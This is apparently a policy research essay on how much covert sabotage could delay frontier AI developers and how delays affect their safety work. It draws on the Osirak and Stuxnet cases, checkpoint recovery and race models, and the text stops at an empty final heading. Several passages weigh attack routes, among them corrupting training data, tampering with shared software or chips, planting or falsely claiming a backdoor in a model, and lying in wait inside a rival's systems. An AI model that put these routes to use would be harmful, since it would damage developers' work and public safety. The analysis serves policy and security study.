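No sabotage of a frontier training run has been confirmed, so the best evidence on delay comes from nuclear programmes. Israel and the United States spent decades trying to slow Iraq's and Iran's programmes, and inspectors' reports and scientists' memoirs give a rough idea of the results. Heavy damage often caused little delay, and at least one attack made the target try much harder.

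### Osirak

In the 1970s France agreed to build Iraq a research reactor, Osirak, which Israel feared Iraq would use to make plutonium for a bomb. Israel first responded covertly. It filed a false laser patent to mislead Arab researchers, according to Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*. In April 1979 its agents set off explosions at the French plant where the reactor core was awaiting shipment. The Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy* reports that bombings at the offices of French and Italian suppliers and the assassination of three scientists also failed to stop the project.

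Time's *Attack* puts the delay from the 1979 explosions at two years. That is hard to believe, because the reactor core had been due to leave France within days. Fields's *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981* reports that Iraq had the reactor by July 1980, fifteen months after the explosions.

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor before it had started operating. Israel claimed to have set Iraq back by at least ten years, and in 2002 its former prime minister Ehud Barak put the delay at up to fifteen. Such claims depend on how soon the reactor would have yielded enough plutonium for a bomb. Even the most sophisticated design needs about 5 kilograms, and the estimates that Reiter collects differ by a factor of eight:

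| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | 8 kg | 7 to 8 months |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Iraq, in 1979 | 2 kg | 2½ years |
| The CIA, in 1983 | 1 kg | 5 years |

Iraq would also have had to hide the work. Reiter calculates that producing enough plutonium for one bomb would have required some 1,200 movements of highly radioactive rods in front of French technicians, who were always on site. France could have ended the effort by withholding fuel. Reiter therefore concludes that the air strike did not substantially delay an Iraqi bomb.

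Jeremy Tamsett had argued the opposite, that the strike forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which proved very difficult. Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991. Reiter replies that Tamsett assumed the reactor could make 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, far above every estimate in the table. By 1991 Iraq had not worked out how to build a bomb from either material, so more plutonium would not have given it one.

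The strike also made Iraq more determined to build nuclear weapons. Using new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, found that it triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, while forcing Iraq onto a slower technical route. Ten years later Iraq was on the threshold of being able to make nuclear weapons. Reiter dates Saddam Hussein's order to build a bomb to 1979, before the strike, but agrees that the effort grew afterwards. Saddam released a leading physicist from prison to work on the programme, and the physicist later ran it. By Reiter's figures, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Those figures come from two Iraqi scientists, one of whom, Khidhir Hamza, is a disputed witness whom Saddam's son-in-law called a "professional liar". The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* gives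 a smaller, tenfold increase in staff and money.

### Stuxnet

The Stuxnet malware probably reached Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2009. The plant used centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that concentrate the kind of uranium needed for reactor fuel or, at higher concentrations, for bombs. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, found that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges around the end of 2009, out of a peak of 8,692. They thought Stuxnet was a reasonable explanation for the losses but could not rule out badly made parts. Up to a tenth of Iran's centrifuges broke every year anyway, so even if Stuxnet caused all the losses, it may have added only about a year's worth of ordinary breakage.

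Iran's production of enriched uranium rose during the three months in which its centrifuges failed, and Jones (2011) found in *What Cyber Attack?* that it was still steady a year later. Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, according to the Cato Institute's *Cyberwar on Iran Won't Work. Here's Why*. Ivanka Barzashka, who wrote *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), thinks the claim that Stuxnet stalled the programme is easy to refute. She even thinks Iran may have gained, because it protected its plants better afterwards while the rest of the world relaxed, as Infosecurity Magazine reports in *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?*

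The attack may still have caused a delay even though output rose. Barzashka concedes that production might have risen even faster without it. Albright and colleagues point out that the plant was producing far less than its design allowed, and that in the following months it used more raw material for each kilogram it enriched. As a crude estimate, if all 8,692 machines had been equally productive, losing 1,000 of them for a year would have reduced output by about six weeks' production. The true figure could be higher, since fewer than half of the machines were enriching uranium at the time.

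Published estimates of the delay caused by Stuxnet run from nothing to two years. In June 2012 David Sanger reported in the *New York Times* that Obama administration officials put it at 18 months to two years. The Arms Control Association's article puts it at months. In a 2011 update quoted by Iran Times, Albright's institute concluded that Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion but not the build-up of enriched uranium. Albright wrote in *David Albright's Blog* that Iran had largely recovered by the end of that year. The longest estimate came from officials of a government that was probably behind the attack, and the production figures do not support it. A delay of a few months seems more likely.

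The damage might have mattered more if it had continued. Albright's institute thought Iran had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges of this type. Iran had installed 9,000 and lost about 2,000 more to Stuxnet and ordinary wear, which left enough for 1,000 to 4,000 replacements. A plant that makes replacements is therefore a better target than the machines already running. Zetter's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* reports that an explosion in July 2020 destroyed about three quarters of a new centrifuge assembly plant at Natanz.

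In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), the political scientist Jon Lindsay argues that Stuxnet is evidence against the idea that hacking gives weak states a cheap way to hurt strong ones. The operation was so complicated that few states could have mounted it, and he judges that it slowed enrichment temporarily at best. This suggests that in AI, the country that has fallen behind has the most reason to sabotage the leader but may be less capable of sabotage than the leader is.

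### Time lost and resolve gained

An attack can cost a project time and also make its owner work faster afterwards. Suppose a project would take another T years to finish. An attack costs it D years, after which its owner puts in more effort and works k times as fast. The project then finishes after D + T/k years, so that

net delay = D − T × (1 − 1/k).

A project ten years from completion might lose three years to an attack, and its owner might respond by doubling the pace. It would then finish after 3 + 5 = 8 years, two years earlier than without the attack. Working 43 per cent faster would cancel the delay.

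How long an attack delays a programme also depends on how advanced the programme is. In the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that a state just starting out may find rebuilding too expensive, or may not find anyone willing to sell it the equipment. Syria, whose reactor Israel bombed in 2007, lacked the scientific capacity to rebuild. A state that has mastered the technology can replace what it lost faster, and has influential people who want to carry on. Iraq fits this pattern poorly, because its programme was at an early stage when Osirak was attacked and it still redoubled its efforts.

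The leading AI developers have mastered their technology, so they should recover quickly. It is less clear whether they could also speed up. A company two years from its goal that lost three months would need to work about 14 per cent faster to make up the time. That would be hard for a company already working at full capacity, at least without cutting safety work. But a government that had left AI to private companies could add money, electricity and staff. If Jacob Stokes is right that AGI is not yet Beijing's guiding aim, China could put much more effort into AI, and evidence of American sabotage would give officials there a good argument for doing so.

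### Why secrecy limits damage

Lennart Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) gives a more general reason to expect small effects. A secret operation exploits flaws in someone else's system, and it fails if the owner finds the intruder too early. Attackers want speed, intensity (large effects) and control, but Maschmeyer argues that more of one usually means less of the others. An attacker in a hurry has less time to study the target. A more destructive operation is easier to notice and more likely to have unplanned effects.

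His evidence comes mainly from Russian operations against Ukraine. In 2015 hackers spent months inside the networks of Ukrainian power companies, then cut off about 225,000 customers for a few hours. The NotPetya malware of 2017 did far more damage, but it spread well beyond Ukraine, reaching the Danish shipping company Maersk and even the Russian oil company Rosneft. Stuxnet was aimed much more carefully, but it also infected computers far from Natanz.

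A saboteur attacking an AI developer would face similar trade-offs. Deleting a half-trained model is fast and dramatic, but the engineers would notice immediately and restore a copy. Slightly corrupting the training data might go unnoticed for months, but it would require detailed knowledge of the project, and a corruption small enough to escape notice might be too small to matter. Tampering with a popular piece of free software could reach many developers at once, possibly including those in the saboteur's own country. Maschmeyer describes only a tendency, and his cases are few, but an operation that was quick, devastating and precise would still be unusual.

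### How an AI developer recovers

Developers regularly save checkpoints, copies of a half-trained model together with whatever else they need to resume the run. A crash destroys only the work done since the last checkpoint. If u is the time for which damage goes unnoticed and r the time that repairs take, then

delay ≈ u + r.

A crash that engineers notice at once and fix in a day delays training by a day. If they take three weeks to notice corrupted data, they must first find the last checkpoint saved before the corruption, then repeat three weeks of training. The delay is longest when a defect appears only in tests of the finished model, because they may then have to repeat the entire run. Even then, they keep their chips, code and experience.

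Frequent accidental failures have made developers good at restarting training runs. The 100,000-chip run at Meta that Salpekar and colleagues describe failed about eighty times a day, and training at that failure rate is possible only with quick restarts. Crude disruption resembles the failures that developers' recovery systems already handle. Gradual corruption is more dangerous because it resembles the arithmetic errors that took Meta's engineers days to trace.

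Large developers could shorten delays further by moving some of the chips they use for serving customers and running experiments to the main training run, though this would reduce their revenue or slow other research. It helps only if they have another cluster large enough for the run, and for the very biggest models they may not have one.

A country with several developers is harder to slow than any one of them. Suppose the best American company is two months ahead of the second best. Sabotage that delays the leader by six months sets the United States back by only about two, because the second company takes over the lead. To delay the country by six months, a saboteur would have to sabotage every company within six months of the front. If there are three and each attack has an independent 60 per cent chance of working, the chance that all three succeed is 0.6 cubed, or about 22 per cent.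 A flaw in something the companies share, such as chips from the same supplier, would improve the saboteur's odds considerably.

Methods also spread between developers, because researchers change jobs and publish papers, and developers train models on the outputs of competitors' models. A failed run therefore rarely erases what a company has learned.

### The dispute over holding a project back

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy doubt that MAIM attacks would keep a determined state from building superintelligence. They argue that a nuclear counterstrike is almost certain to cause devastation, whereas nobody knows how well sabotage would work. A developer can rebuild a data centre, move its training elsewhere, spread the work over many sites or put its computers underground. Much of the progress also comes from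 better algorithms, which don't depend on any particular building.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier development is unusually vulnerable to interference. Data centres are hard to bury, security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply chains for the best chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. Developers could fix some of these weaknesses, but spending the time and money to do so would set them back in the race. A rival might therefore slow a project just by making its owner expect an attack.

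Each side seems right about a different kind of attack. Hendrycks and Khoja make a convincing case that a state willing to fire missiles or blockade chip factories could hold a project back for a long time. But those acts are far above the threshold, and no plausible tolerant norm would allow them. Covert interference relies mainly on weak security, which lets an attacker in but does not stop the victim from restoring a checkpoint. Wildeford and Delaney's doubts are therefore more persuasive about interference below the threshold. The main exception would be secret tampering with the chip supply, which could affect several developers at once and would take much longer to fix.

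The same distinction affects Delaney's solo estimate of a 60 per cent chance that a fearful China would delay American AI by at least six months. The attacks Delaney considers include missile strikes and even high-altitude nuclear explosions. The chance of so long a delay should be considerably lower if China used only covert cyberattacks and corrupt insiders.

Delaney suggests that China could make covert sabotage more effective by inserting a hidden backdoor in an American model, or simply by claiming to have done so. The model would still work, but the American government might no longer trust it for military purposes. Checking a very large model for a flaw that may not exist could take longer than retraining from a checkpoint, and engineers might not agree on when they had checked enough. A false claim would require almost no resources, but China would have to give up deniability, and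 Washington might stop believing such claims after the first few.

### What a delay is worth in capability

METR, a research group that tests AI models, measures their ability by the length of the tasks they can complete, counted as the time a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it found that the length of task models complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months. A delay of m months therefore corresponds to a factor of 2 to the power m/3.6:

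| Delay | Doublings lost | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 3 months | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 10 |

METR's best result for a public model was a task length of 27 hours. A six-month delay would leave a developer with a model that could handle tasks of about eight and a half hours. At the same rate of progress, the seven-month American lead amounts to a factor of about 3.8 in task length, and sabotage that delayed the United States by two months would reduce that factor to 2.6.

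These factors do not measure power, since most of METR's tasks involve software and a model that can work alone for three times as long does not make its owner three times as powerful. The calculation also assumes that progress stops during a delay, but researchers keep improving their methods while a cluster is down, so the restarted run may well produce a better model than the original would have. The pace of progress could also change. At the doubling time of about seven months that METR found in March 2025, a six-month delay amounts to a factor of only 1.8.

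When a delay happens may matter more than how long it lasts. During the tenfold intelligence recursion that Hendrycks and colleagues fear, a one-month delay would deprive the victim of as much progress as a ten-month delay would at the earlier pace. That gives a saboteur a reason to get into a rival's systems early and wait to interfere until the recursion starts.

### AI on both sides of an intrusion

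In 2026 AI made it much cheaper to find the flaws that intruders use. That July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that a model working with one researcher had found a serious attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature standard that experts had studied for two years. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000. According to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches*, the makers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 per cent of websites, released emergency fixes in October for two critical flaws that researchers had found in audits with OpenAI and Google models.

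On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* does not identify the algorithms, and describes the weaknesses as no immediate threat to the public. Computers use cryptography to check that a software update came from its maker. A state that could forge that proof could plant code in a developer's systems without months of preparation. Nobody has said publicly whether the new weaknesses would make this possible.

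In each case, the people who found the flaws were trying to fix them. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, before anyone had used it. Repairs are slower for software that people already depend on. Word of the PHP flaws leaked early, and the BBC and others limited access to their sites while they worked on repairs, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem*.

Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, offers a model of this contest. Let p be the chance of a break-in when neither side uses AI, h the factor by which AI strengthens the attack, and E the protection that the defender's own AI adds. The chance of a break-in is then

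q = p × h / [p × h + (1 − p) × (1 + E)].

Suppose p is 20 per cent. If AI doubles the strength of the attack and the defender does nothing, the chance rises to 33 per cent. A defender who invests enough to make E equal to 3 lowers it to 11 per cent. But attackers also use AI to get around particular defences, and if they halve E, the chance rises to 17 per cent. These illustrative numbers show why Bono expects each investment in defence to lose some of its value once attackers adapt.

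Large organisations have many systems to protect, which normally favours the attacker. Bono finds that this advantage disappears if defenders fully apply what they learn from an attack on one system to protecting every other. American developers could do something similar by telling each other about intrusions, but each has a reason to leave the work to the others, and developers in rival countries are unlikely to share anything. Shared warnings would also not prevent the initial break-in when the attacker enters through a common supplier.

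For now the front-runners have the best tools, because the companies that found the new cryptographic weaknesses are also ahead in the race. This supports Lindsay's view that hacking favours the strong, although the advantage may last only until rivals build or steal similar models. AI might also ease Maschmeyer's trilemma by letting attackers study a target in days instead of months. But easier intrusion should increase the number of successful attacks more than the delay each one causes. A developer with clean checkpoints can recover from an AI-assisted attack much as it would from any other, and may use AI to find the fault sooner.

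### Errors to watch for

People often measure damage by the delay it causes. Suppose malware wastes $50 million worth of computing on a cluster of 100,000 chips. If each chip costs two dollars an hour to run, the cluster costs $4.8 million a day, so the victim loses about ten days of work. It might lose less if it has spare chips, and much more if nobody can find the cause.

Damage also delays a project only if it holds up the step that everything else is waiting for. If a developer's new chips arrive in June, wrecking its cooling system in March may cause no delay, because there may be time to repair it before then. For the same reason, delays from separate setbacks do not necessarily add up. If a power failure and a corrupted dataset each take three months to fix, and engineers can work on both at once, the project loses three months rather than six.

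People who publish estimates of delay often have a reason to skew them, because attackers want to seem effective and victims want to seem unharmed. After Stuxnet, Iran's President Ahmadinejad admitted only to problems with "a limited number" of centrifuges, while the head of the country's atomic energy organisation said his staff had stopped the virus before it did any harm. An AI company might play down a setback to reassure investors, or exaggerate it to get government protection.

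Sabotage also slows the saboteur's own progress. Specialists who spend a year studying a rival's training system could have spent it improving their own country's models. If their absence slows their own side by one month and the operation slows the rival by two, the gap changes by only one month.

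## What a setback does to a developer's safety work

A developer that loses two months to sabotage can release its model late or try to make up the time, perhaps by cutting safety work. The cut is tempting because skipping the last round of tests doesn't make the model any less capable at release.

Economists and philosophers have modelled how much safety work developers choose to do in a race, but few of their models include sabotage. The models give different results on whether slowing a developer makes its AI safer, mainly because they rest on different assumptions about how AI becomes safer. In some, a developer has to give up some of its lead to make its AI safer, while in others safety research advances with time, whoever is ahead.

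### How a lead pays for safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

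The teams also care who wins. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, whoever causes it, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the front-runner is ahead by Δ. If the front-runner chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing safety just below s − Δ, and it would then succeed with about that probability. If the second team stays behind, the front-runner succeeds with probability s, which the second team values at 1 − e. Overtaking does not pay as long as

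s − Δ ≤ s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The front-runner can therefore afford safety of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, without tempting its rival to take bigger risks.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the front-runner chooses safety of 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40 per cent. If sabotage reduces the front-runner's capability by 0.1, the lead falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 60 per cent. The same damage to the second team widens the lead to 0.4 and cuts the chance of disaster to 20 per cent.

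Very heavy damage, however, could make the race safer than it was before the attack. If sabotage took 0.7 off the front-runner's capability, the other team would lead by 0.4. In this model the danger comes from a close race, so sabotage is most harmful when it brings the leader level with its rival.

Sabotage could also increase enmity, which would make the race more dangerous even if the sabotage caused no delay. If a failed attack raised enmity (e) from 0.5 to 0.6, a front-runner with a lead of 0.3 would cut its safety from 0.6 to 0.5. The effect might be smaller if governments came to see sabotage as routine, much as they see espionage.

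The number of competitors matters because races with more teams are usually closer. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random from the same range, so the average gap between the best two teams is a third of that range with two teams and a sixth with five. Forcing a team out could therefore widen the average gap, though covert sabotage rarely does that much damage.

These results assume that teams know each other's capabilities, and some change when capabilities are hidden. The model also assumes that each team makes its safety choice only once. A real developer can change its plans after a setback, so it is useful to apply the same logic over time.

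### An illustrative race in months

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the leader finishes a powerful model in month 24 and its follower will finish a similar one in month 30. The leader wants to release first but is otherwise careful, so it does safety work until one month before the follower is ready. After m months of safety work, the risk that the model causes a disaster is

0.3 × exp(−m/4).

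With no safety work the risk is 30 per cent, and each month of safety work reduces the remaining risk by about 22 per cent. If nobody interferes, the leader does five months of safety work and releases in month 29 with a risk of 8.6 per cent. The table shows how a four-month delay changes this plan. In the last column, the follower also reacts by skipping three months of checks during development to catch up.

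| Who loses four months | Release | Months of safety work | Risk of disaster | Risk if the follower also skips checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Month 29 | 5 | 8.6% | 18.2% |
| The leader | Month 29 | 1 | 23.4% | 30% |
| The follower | Month 33 | 9 | 3.2% | 6.7% |
| Both | Month 33 | 5 | 8.6% | 18.2% |

Delaying the leader by four months nearly triples the risk of loss of control and does not postpone the release. The follower's progress sets the release date, so the leader takes all four months out of its safety work. Someone who counted only the leader's lost months would consider the attack a success. The attack raises the chance of loss of control by about 15 percentage points. This increase is Δc in the sum used to decide whether a norm makes the race more dangerous. If war and loss of control were equally bad, the attack would be worthwhile only if it made war at least about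 15 points less likely.

Delaying the follower has the opposite effect because it gives the leader more time. But the follower may try to make up the lost time. If it skips three months of checks, it will be ready in month 31 instead of month 34, and the leader will have to release in month 30. The risk is then 6.7 per cent, so most of the gain disappears. If the follower made up all four months of the delay, the whole gain would disappear.

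The leader also has to notice that the follower has sped up. If it doesn't, and still plans to release in month 33, the follower releases first, in month 31, with no safety work after finishing its model and a risk of at least 30 per cent. Assuming the follower would not have sprinted without the sabotage, sabotaging it lowers the overall risk only if the chance of such a hidden sprint is below about 20 per cent.

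Delaying the leader may also tempt its follower to skip checks. A follower that skips three months of checks can finish in month 27. That is too late to win if the leader is ready in month 24, but early enough if sabotage holds the leader back until month 28. The risk is then 30 per cent, because staying ahead leaves the follower no time for safety work.

As in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a much longer delay would be less dangerous. If the leader lost twelve months, the follower would be six months ahead and could do five months of safety work, and the risk would return to 8.6 per cent. The worst delay is about six months, which brings the two developers level. Covert sabotage typically delays its victim by weeks or months, and Epoch AI puts the American lead at seven months on average. Sabotaging the American leader would therefore be much more likely to narrow its lead, which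 is the dangerous case, than to reverse it.

### Which rival sets the pace, and how leaders use their time

In this example, the leader's time for safety work depends on its nearest competitor, which may be in the same country. Suppose a second American company will be ready in month 26 and a Chinese developer in month 30. The leader will release in month 25, after one month of safety work and with a risk of 23.4 per cent, even if the Chinese developer is delayed. An American operation to delay that developer would therefore gain no time for safety work. Washington could gain more time by persuading American companies to wait for each other.

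Leaders may also use a lead for something other than safety. A company that always does one month of safety work, however far ahead it is, runs a risk of 23.4 per cent with or without sabotage. Delaying it by three months would not make it less safe and would postpone the danger. Sabotage therefore does the most damage to safety work at developers that would have used their lead for it.

It is hard to know how many developers would. *Against racing to AGI* notes that in 2024 OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on aligning systems more capable than people. The company had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured at the time, and reportedly broke that promise. As far as anyone knows, nobody had sabotaged OpenAI, which suggests that some developers neglect safety work even without a setback. The example may therefore overstate how much safety work is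 lost to sabotage.

However, leaders do say they want more time. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. The heads of several other companies supported the idea. A common objection is that a company that slows down will lose its place to a rival.

### Racing and pacing

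Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when companies would slow down without a government forcing them to. Two companies each choose how fast to develop at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which could represent alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more capable company is at or below the threshold. When that company is above it, a disaster that would end both companies' profits can occur at any time, at a rate (the hazard) that rises with the distance above the threshold.

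Each company is self-interested, and its profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh compare a pattern in which both companies always race with one they call pacing. In pacing, the company that is behind races to catch up, while the leader slows or pauses if safety is near enough to make waiting worthwhile. Once the companies are level and at the threshold, both advance only as fast as safety does.

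Which pattern can last depends on the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the threshold exactly as attractive as it is under the true, changing hazard:

| Effective hazard | Which pattern is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g) × (α − β) | Only racing |
| Between the two limits | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g) × α | Only pacing |

An equilibrium here is a pattern that neither company can improve on by changing its own behaviour. The lower limit comes from comparing both companies racing with both pacing. Racing adds 1 − g to the speed of both, which raises each one's profits by α − β for every unit of extra capability. If the loss from the hazard is smaller than that gain, either company would abandon pacing. The upper limit applies to a company whose rival will race anyway. If it slowed down, it would lose the full α in profits for each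 unit of capability, since the rival's progress hurts it either way, so slowing is worthwhile only if the hazard is higher.

For example, if α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. At an effective hazard of 0.8, each company will pace if it expects the other to pace, and race if it expects the other to race.

Delay has a benefit here that it lacks in the earlier example, because the safety threshold rises whatever the companies do. If sabotage halts the leader for four months and the follower does not overtake it, the threshold rises relative to the frontier by the equivalent of two months of full-speed frontier progress. The hazard falls even if the leader does no safety work during the halt.

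But interference could also push companies from pacing into racing. Suppose the saboteur damages safety research along with everything else, and g falls from 0.5 to 0.3. The limits rise to 0.7 and 1.4. At an effective hazard of 0.6, pacing was possible before the attack, whereas afterwards only racing is. (The calculation treats the hazard as constant above the threshold, so that a change in g does not affect it.)

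Between the limits, sabotage can do harm by changing what the victim expects, even if it changes neither the hazard nor the speed of safety research. A company that has been pacing because it trusted its rival to do the same might take an attack as evidence that the rival is racing, and start racing too. Fudenberg and Koh also find that it is harder to keep impatient companies pacing, and a developer that expects to lose its project to sabotage eventually has good reason to be impatient.

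### What a delay is worth when safety research continues

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) roughly estimates how much time safety research needs. It models the period between an AI that can automate the work of machine learning engineers and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three competing laboratories get through this period in 18 months. They would take 69 months under a common rule that set the same share of computing power for research at each.

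In Gan's model, each month of safety research reduces the remaining danger by about 8 per cent, and four months reduce it by 29 per cent. These gains explain why a slower race can be much safer, with the chance of catastrophe falling from 75 per cent when the laboratories race to about 4 per cent under the common rule. The 75 per cent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan fitted the value of safety research to the same scenario. The results are useful for comparing policies but are not forecasts.

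When one laboratory alone slows to the pace a common rule would set, its rivals slow only part of the way, and risk falls much less than it would if the rule bound them all. Sabotage resembles this case because it forces one developer to slow down, so it should also reduce risk less than an agreement that binds everyone. Unlike a laboratory that has chosen restraint, the victim will also try to recover the lost time.

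Delays are also hard to cause in this model, because computing power doubles every six months. A laboratory that halves its research computing for the whole period finishes after 22.1 months instead of 18. By the same formula, a saboteur that disabled half of the laboratory's research chips for that long would delay it by only about four months.

If four more months of outside research cut the risk by 29 per cent, in line with Gan's estimate, delaying both developers in the illustrative race would lower it from 8.6 to about 6.1 per cent. Delaying only the leader would allow no extra time for outside research, because the release would still happen in month 29. A saboteur who wants to give the world more time has to delay every developer that could release soon.

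### Whether greater danger makes a developer stop

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a developer with little time might not slow down, however likely or terrible a disaster becomes, if both sides would suffer from it equally.

Consider a developer deciding whether to release first or let its rival do so. Let V be the value of winning and C the cost of a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is p₁ if the developer releases first and p₂ if it waits and the rival releases. Its gain from going first is then

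V − (p₁ − p₂) × C.

If both chances are 5 per cent, C drops out, and the developer has the same reason to hurry whether it would lose 100 or a million in a catastrophe. Tan calls the resulting range of conditions the "suicide region", in which rational competitors release AI even though they expect to lose by it. The region grows as the possible catastrophe gets worse, because release becomes an expected loss under more conditions and the competitors still go ahead.

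Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In their model, two countries choose between a baseline programme and an accelerated one that neglects risk. Cooperation becomes more stable once the perceived danger of acceleration exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan attributes the difference to timing, since Abraham and colleagues study countries that have yet to choose, while Tan's competitors are already racing and assume their opponent will continue.

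In the formula, the decision also depends on whether waiting makes a catastrophe less likely, which may be another reason for the disagreement. Suppose V is 10 and C is 1,000. If the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent either way, going first gains the developer 10. If waiting would reduce the chance to 3 per cent, perhaps because the rival is more careful, going first leaves it 10 worse off. Because C is so much larger than V, a small difference in care is enough to reverse the decision.

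Sabotage could change that difference. A developer that believes its rival has suffered a setback may also believe the rival is cutting safety work to catch up. If the developer now puts p₂ at 10 per cent, going first gains it 60, and its fear of disaster gives it a reason to hurry. This reasoning would be especially dangerous if both sides had been sabotaged and each thought the other had become careless.

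Tan's result is weaker when losing the race is bearable. Tan assumes that the winner dominates every field, so the model gives the second mover almost nothing. Abraham and colleagues give the second mover a positive payoff because a country can benefit from adopting an AI that another country built. Tan agrees that sharing the winner's gains would help and proposes it as a remedy, along with making developers liable for the harm they risk.

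### What these models leave out

None of these five race models includes a player who can attack another. They can show how a smaller lead or slower research would affect safety, but sabotage has to be added as an outside change. A real attack can change several things at once. Corrupting a training run, for example, might reduce a developer's lead, destroy the records its safety staff were using and raise enmity between rivals.

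It might also make the model more dangerous. In the illustrative race, a model with no safety work has a 30 per cent risk of causing a disaster. If corrupted data raised that to 40 per cent, the risk after five months of safety work would be 11.5 per cent instead of 8.6 per cent, even with no delay. A developer that has found one planted fault should look for others, so it needs more testing when it is already behind schedule.

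The models also assume that developers know why they are behind. A developer that mistakes sabotage for a hardware failure may simply repeat the work. One that suspects a foreign government may conclude that the race has become more hostile and cut its tests. The size of the delay alone would therefore not predict how a developer responds.

### What contests show about saboteurs

Economists have studied sabotage most closely in promotion contests, where employees can get ahead by working harder or by harming a colleague's work. *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (Lazear, 1989) shows that a large pay gap between winner and loser gives employees more reason both to work hard and to sabotage each other. Narrowing the gap reduces sabotage but also gives employees less reason to work hard.

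The same reasoning applies to AI, except that an employer wants its staff to work hard, while people worried about accidents might be glad if AI developers put less effort into going fast. Sharing the benefits of AI more evenly could therefore weaken the motives for both sabotage and haste, while rhetoric about a winner-take-all race should strengthen them.

Sport provides some evidence for Lazear's argument. *Sabotage in Contests*, a survey by Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015), reports that when Spanish football raised the reward for a win from two league points to three, teams fielded more attackers but also fielded more defenders and committed more fouls. A rule change in judo is more relevant to the question of a tolerant norm. In 2009, new rules let fighters commit one offence without a penalty, and the total number of offences increased. This is what one would expect if tolerating some sabotage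 led to more of it, but the case is only suggestive because judo fighters compete in public under a referee.

Saboteurs usually target the strongest competitor. Chowdhury and Gürtler trace the idea to an old puzzle about a gunfight among three people, in which the best shot may not be the most likely to survive because the other two shoot at him first. In laboratory experiments with three contestants, players who are ahead before the last round suffer the most sabotage. Weaker players may also turn to sabotage because they gain less from ordinary effort. If AI developers behaved the same way, they would attack the front-runner, whose loss of time does the most harm to safety in the illustrative race.

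The usual incentive has exceptions. A player may attack a weak opponent early to remove it from the contest, and a country that feared accidents more than defeat would target careless developers whatever their rank. But a norm that tolerates interference without specifying which projects are acceptable targets would leave the usual incentive in place.

The incentive to sabotage also depends on the number of contestants. Konrad (2000), in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, calls sabotage a "small number" phenomenon. With only two contestants, the saboteur gets the whole benefit of harming its rival, but with ten, it bears the whole burden and shares the benefit with the other eight. Two governments that each see the other as the only serious competitor therefore have a strong incentive to interfere. The incentive is weaker between companies, because part of the benefit of delaying one American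 laboratory goes to the others.

Findings in contest theory differ on whether sabotage makes competitors work more or less. Konrad finds that contestants in a lobbying contest may spend more on winning when sabotage is possible. Chowdhury and Gürtler mostly report that contestants who expect sabotage put in less effort, since some of it will be wasted, and that they may avoid an early lead that would make them a target. In one experiment, people on a fixed wage worked less when others could damage their results, even though nobody earned more by ranking higher.

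The experimental evidence favours the view that setbacks discourage competitors, but the people in those experiments were competing for small sums or for status. A government that believes a rival's superintelligence would threaten its survival cannot lose interest so easily. After a setback, it may reduce its effort only if it has a safe alternative to winning.

### An experiment on falling behind

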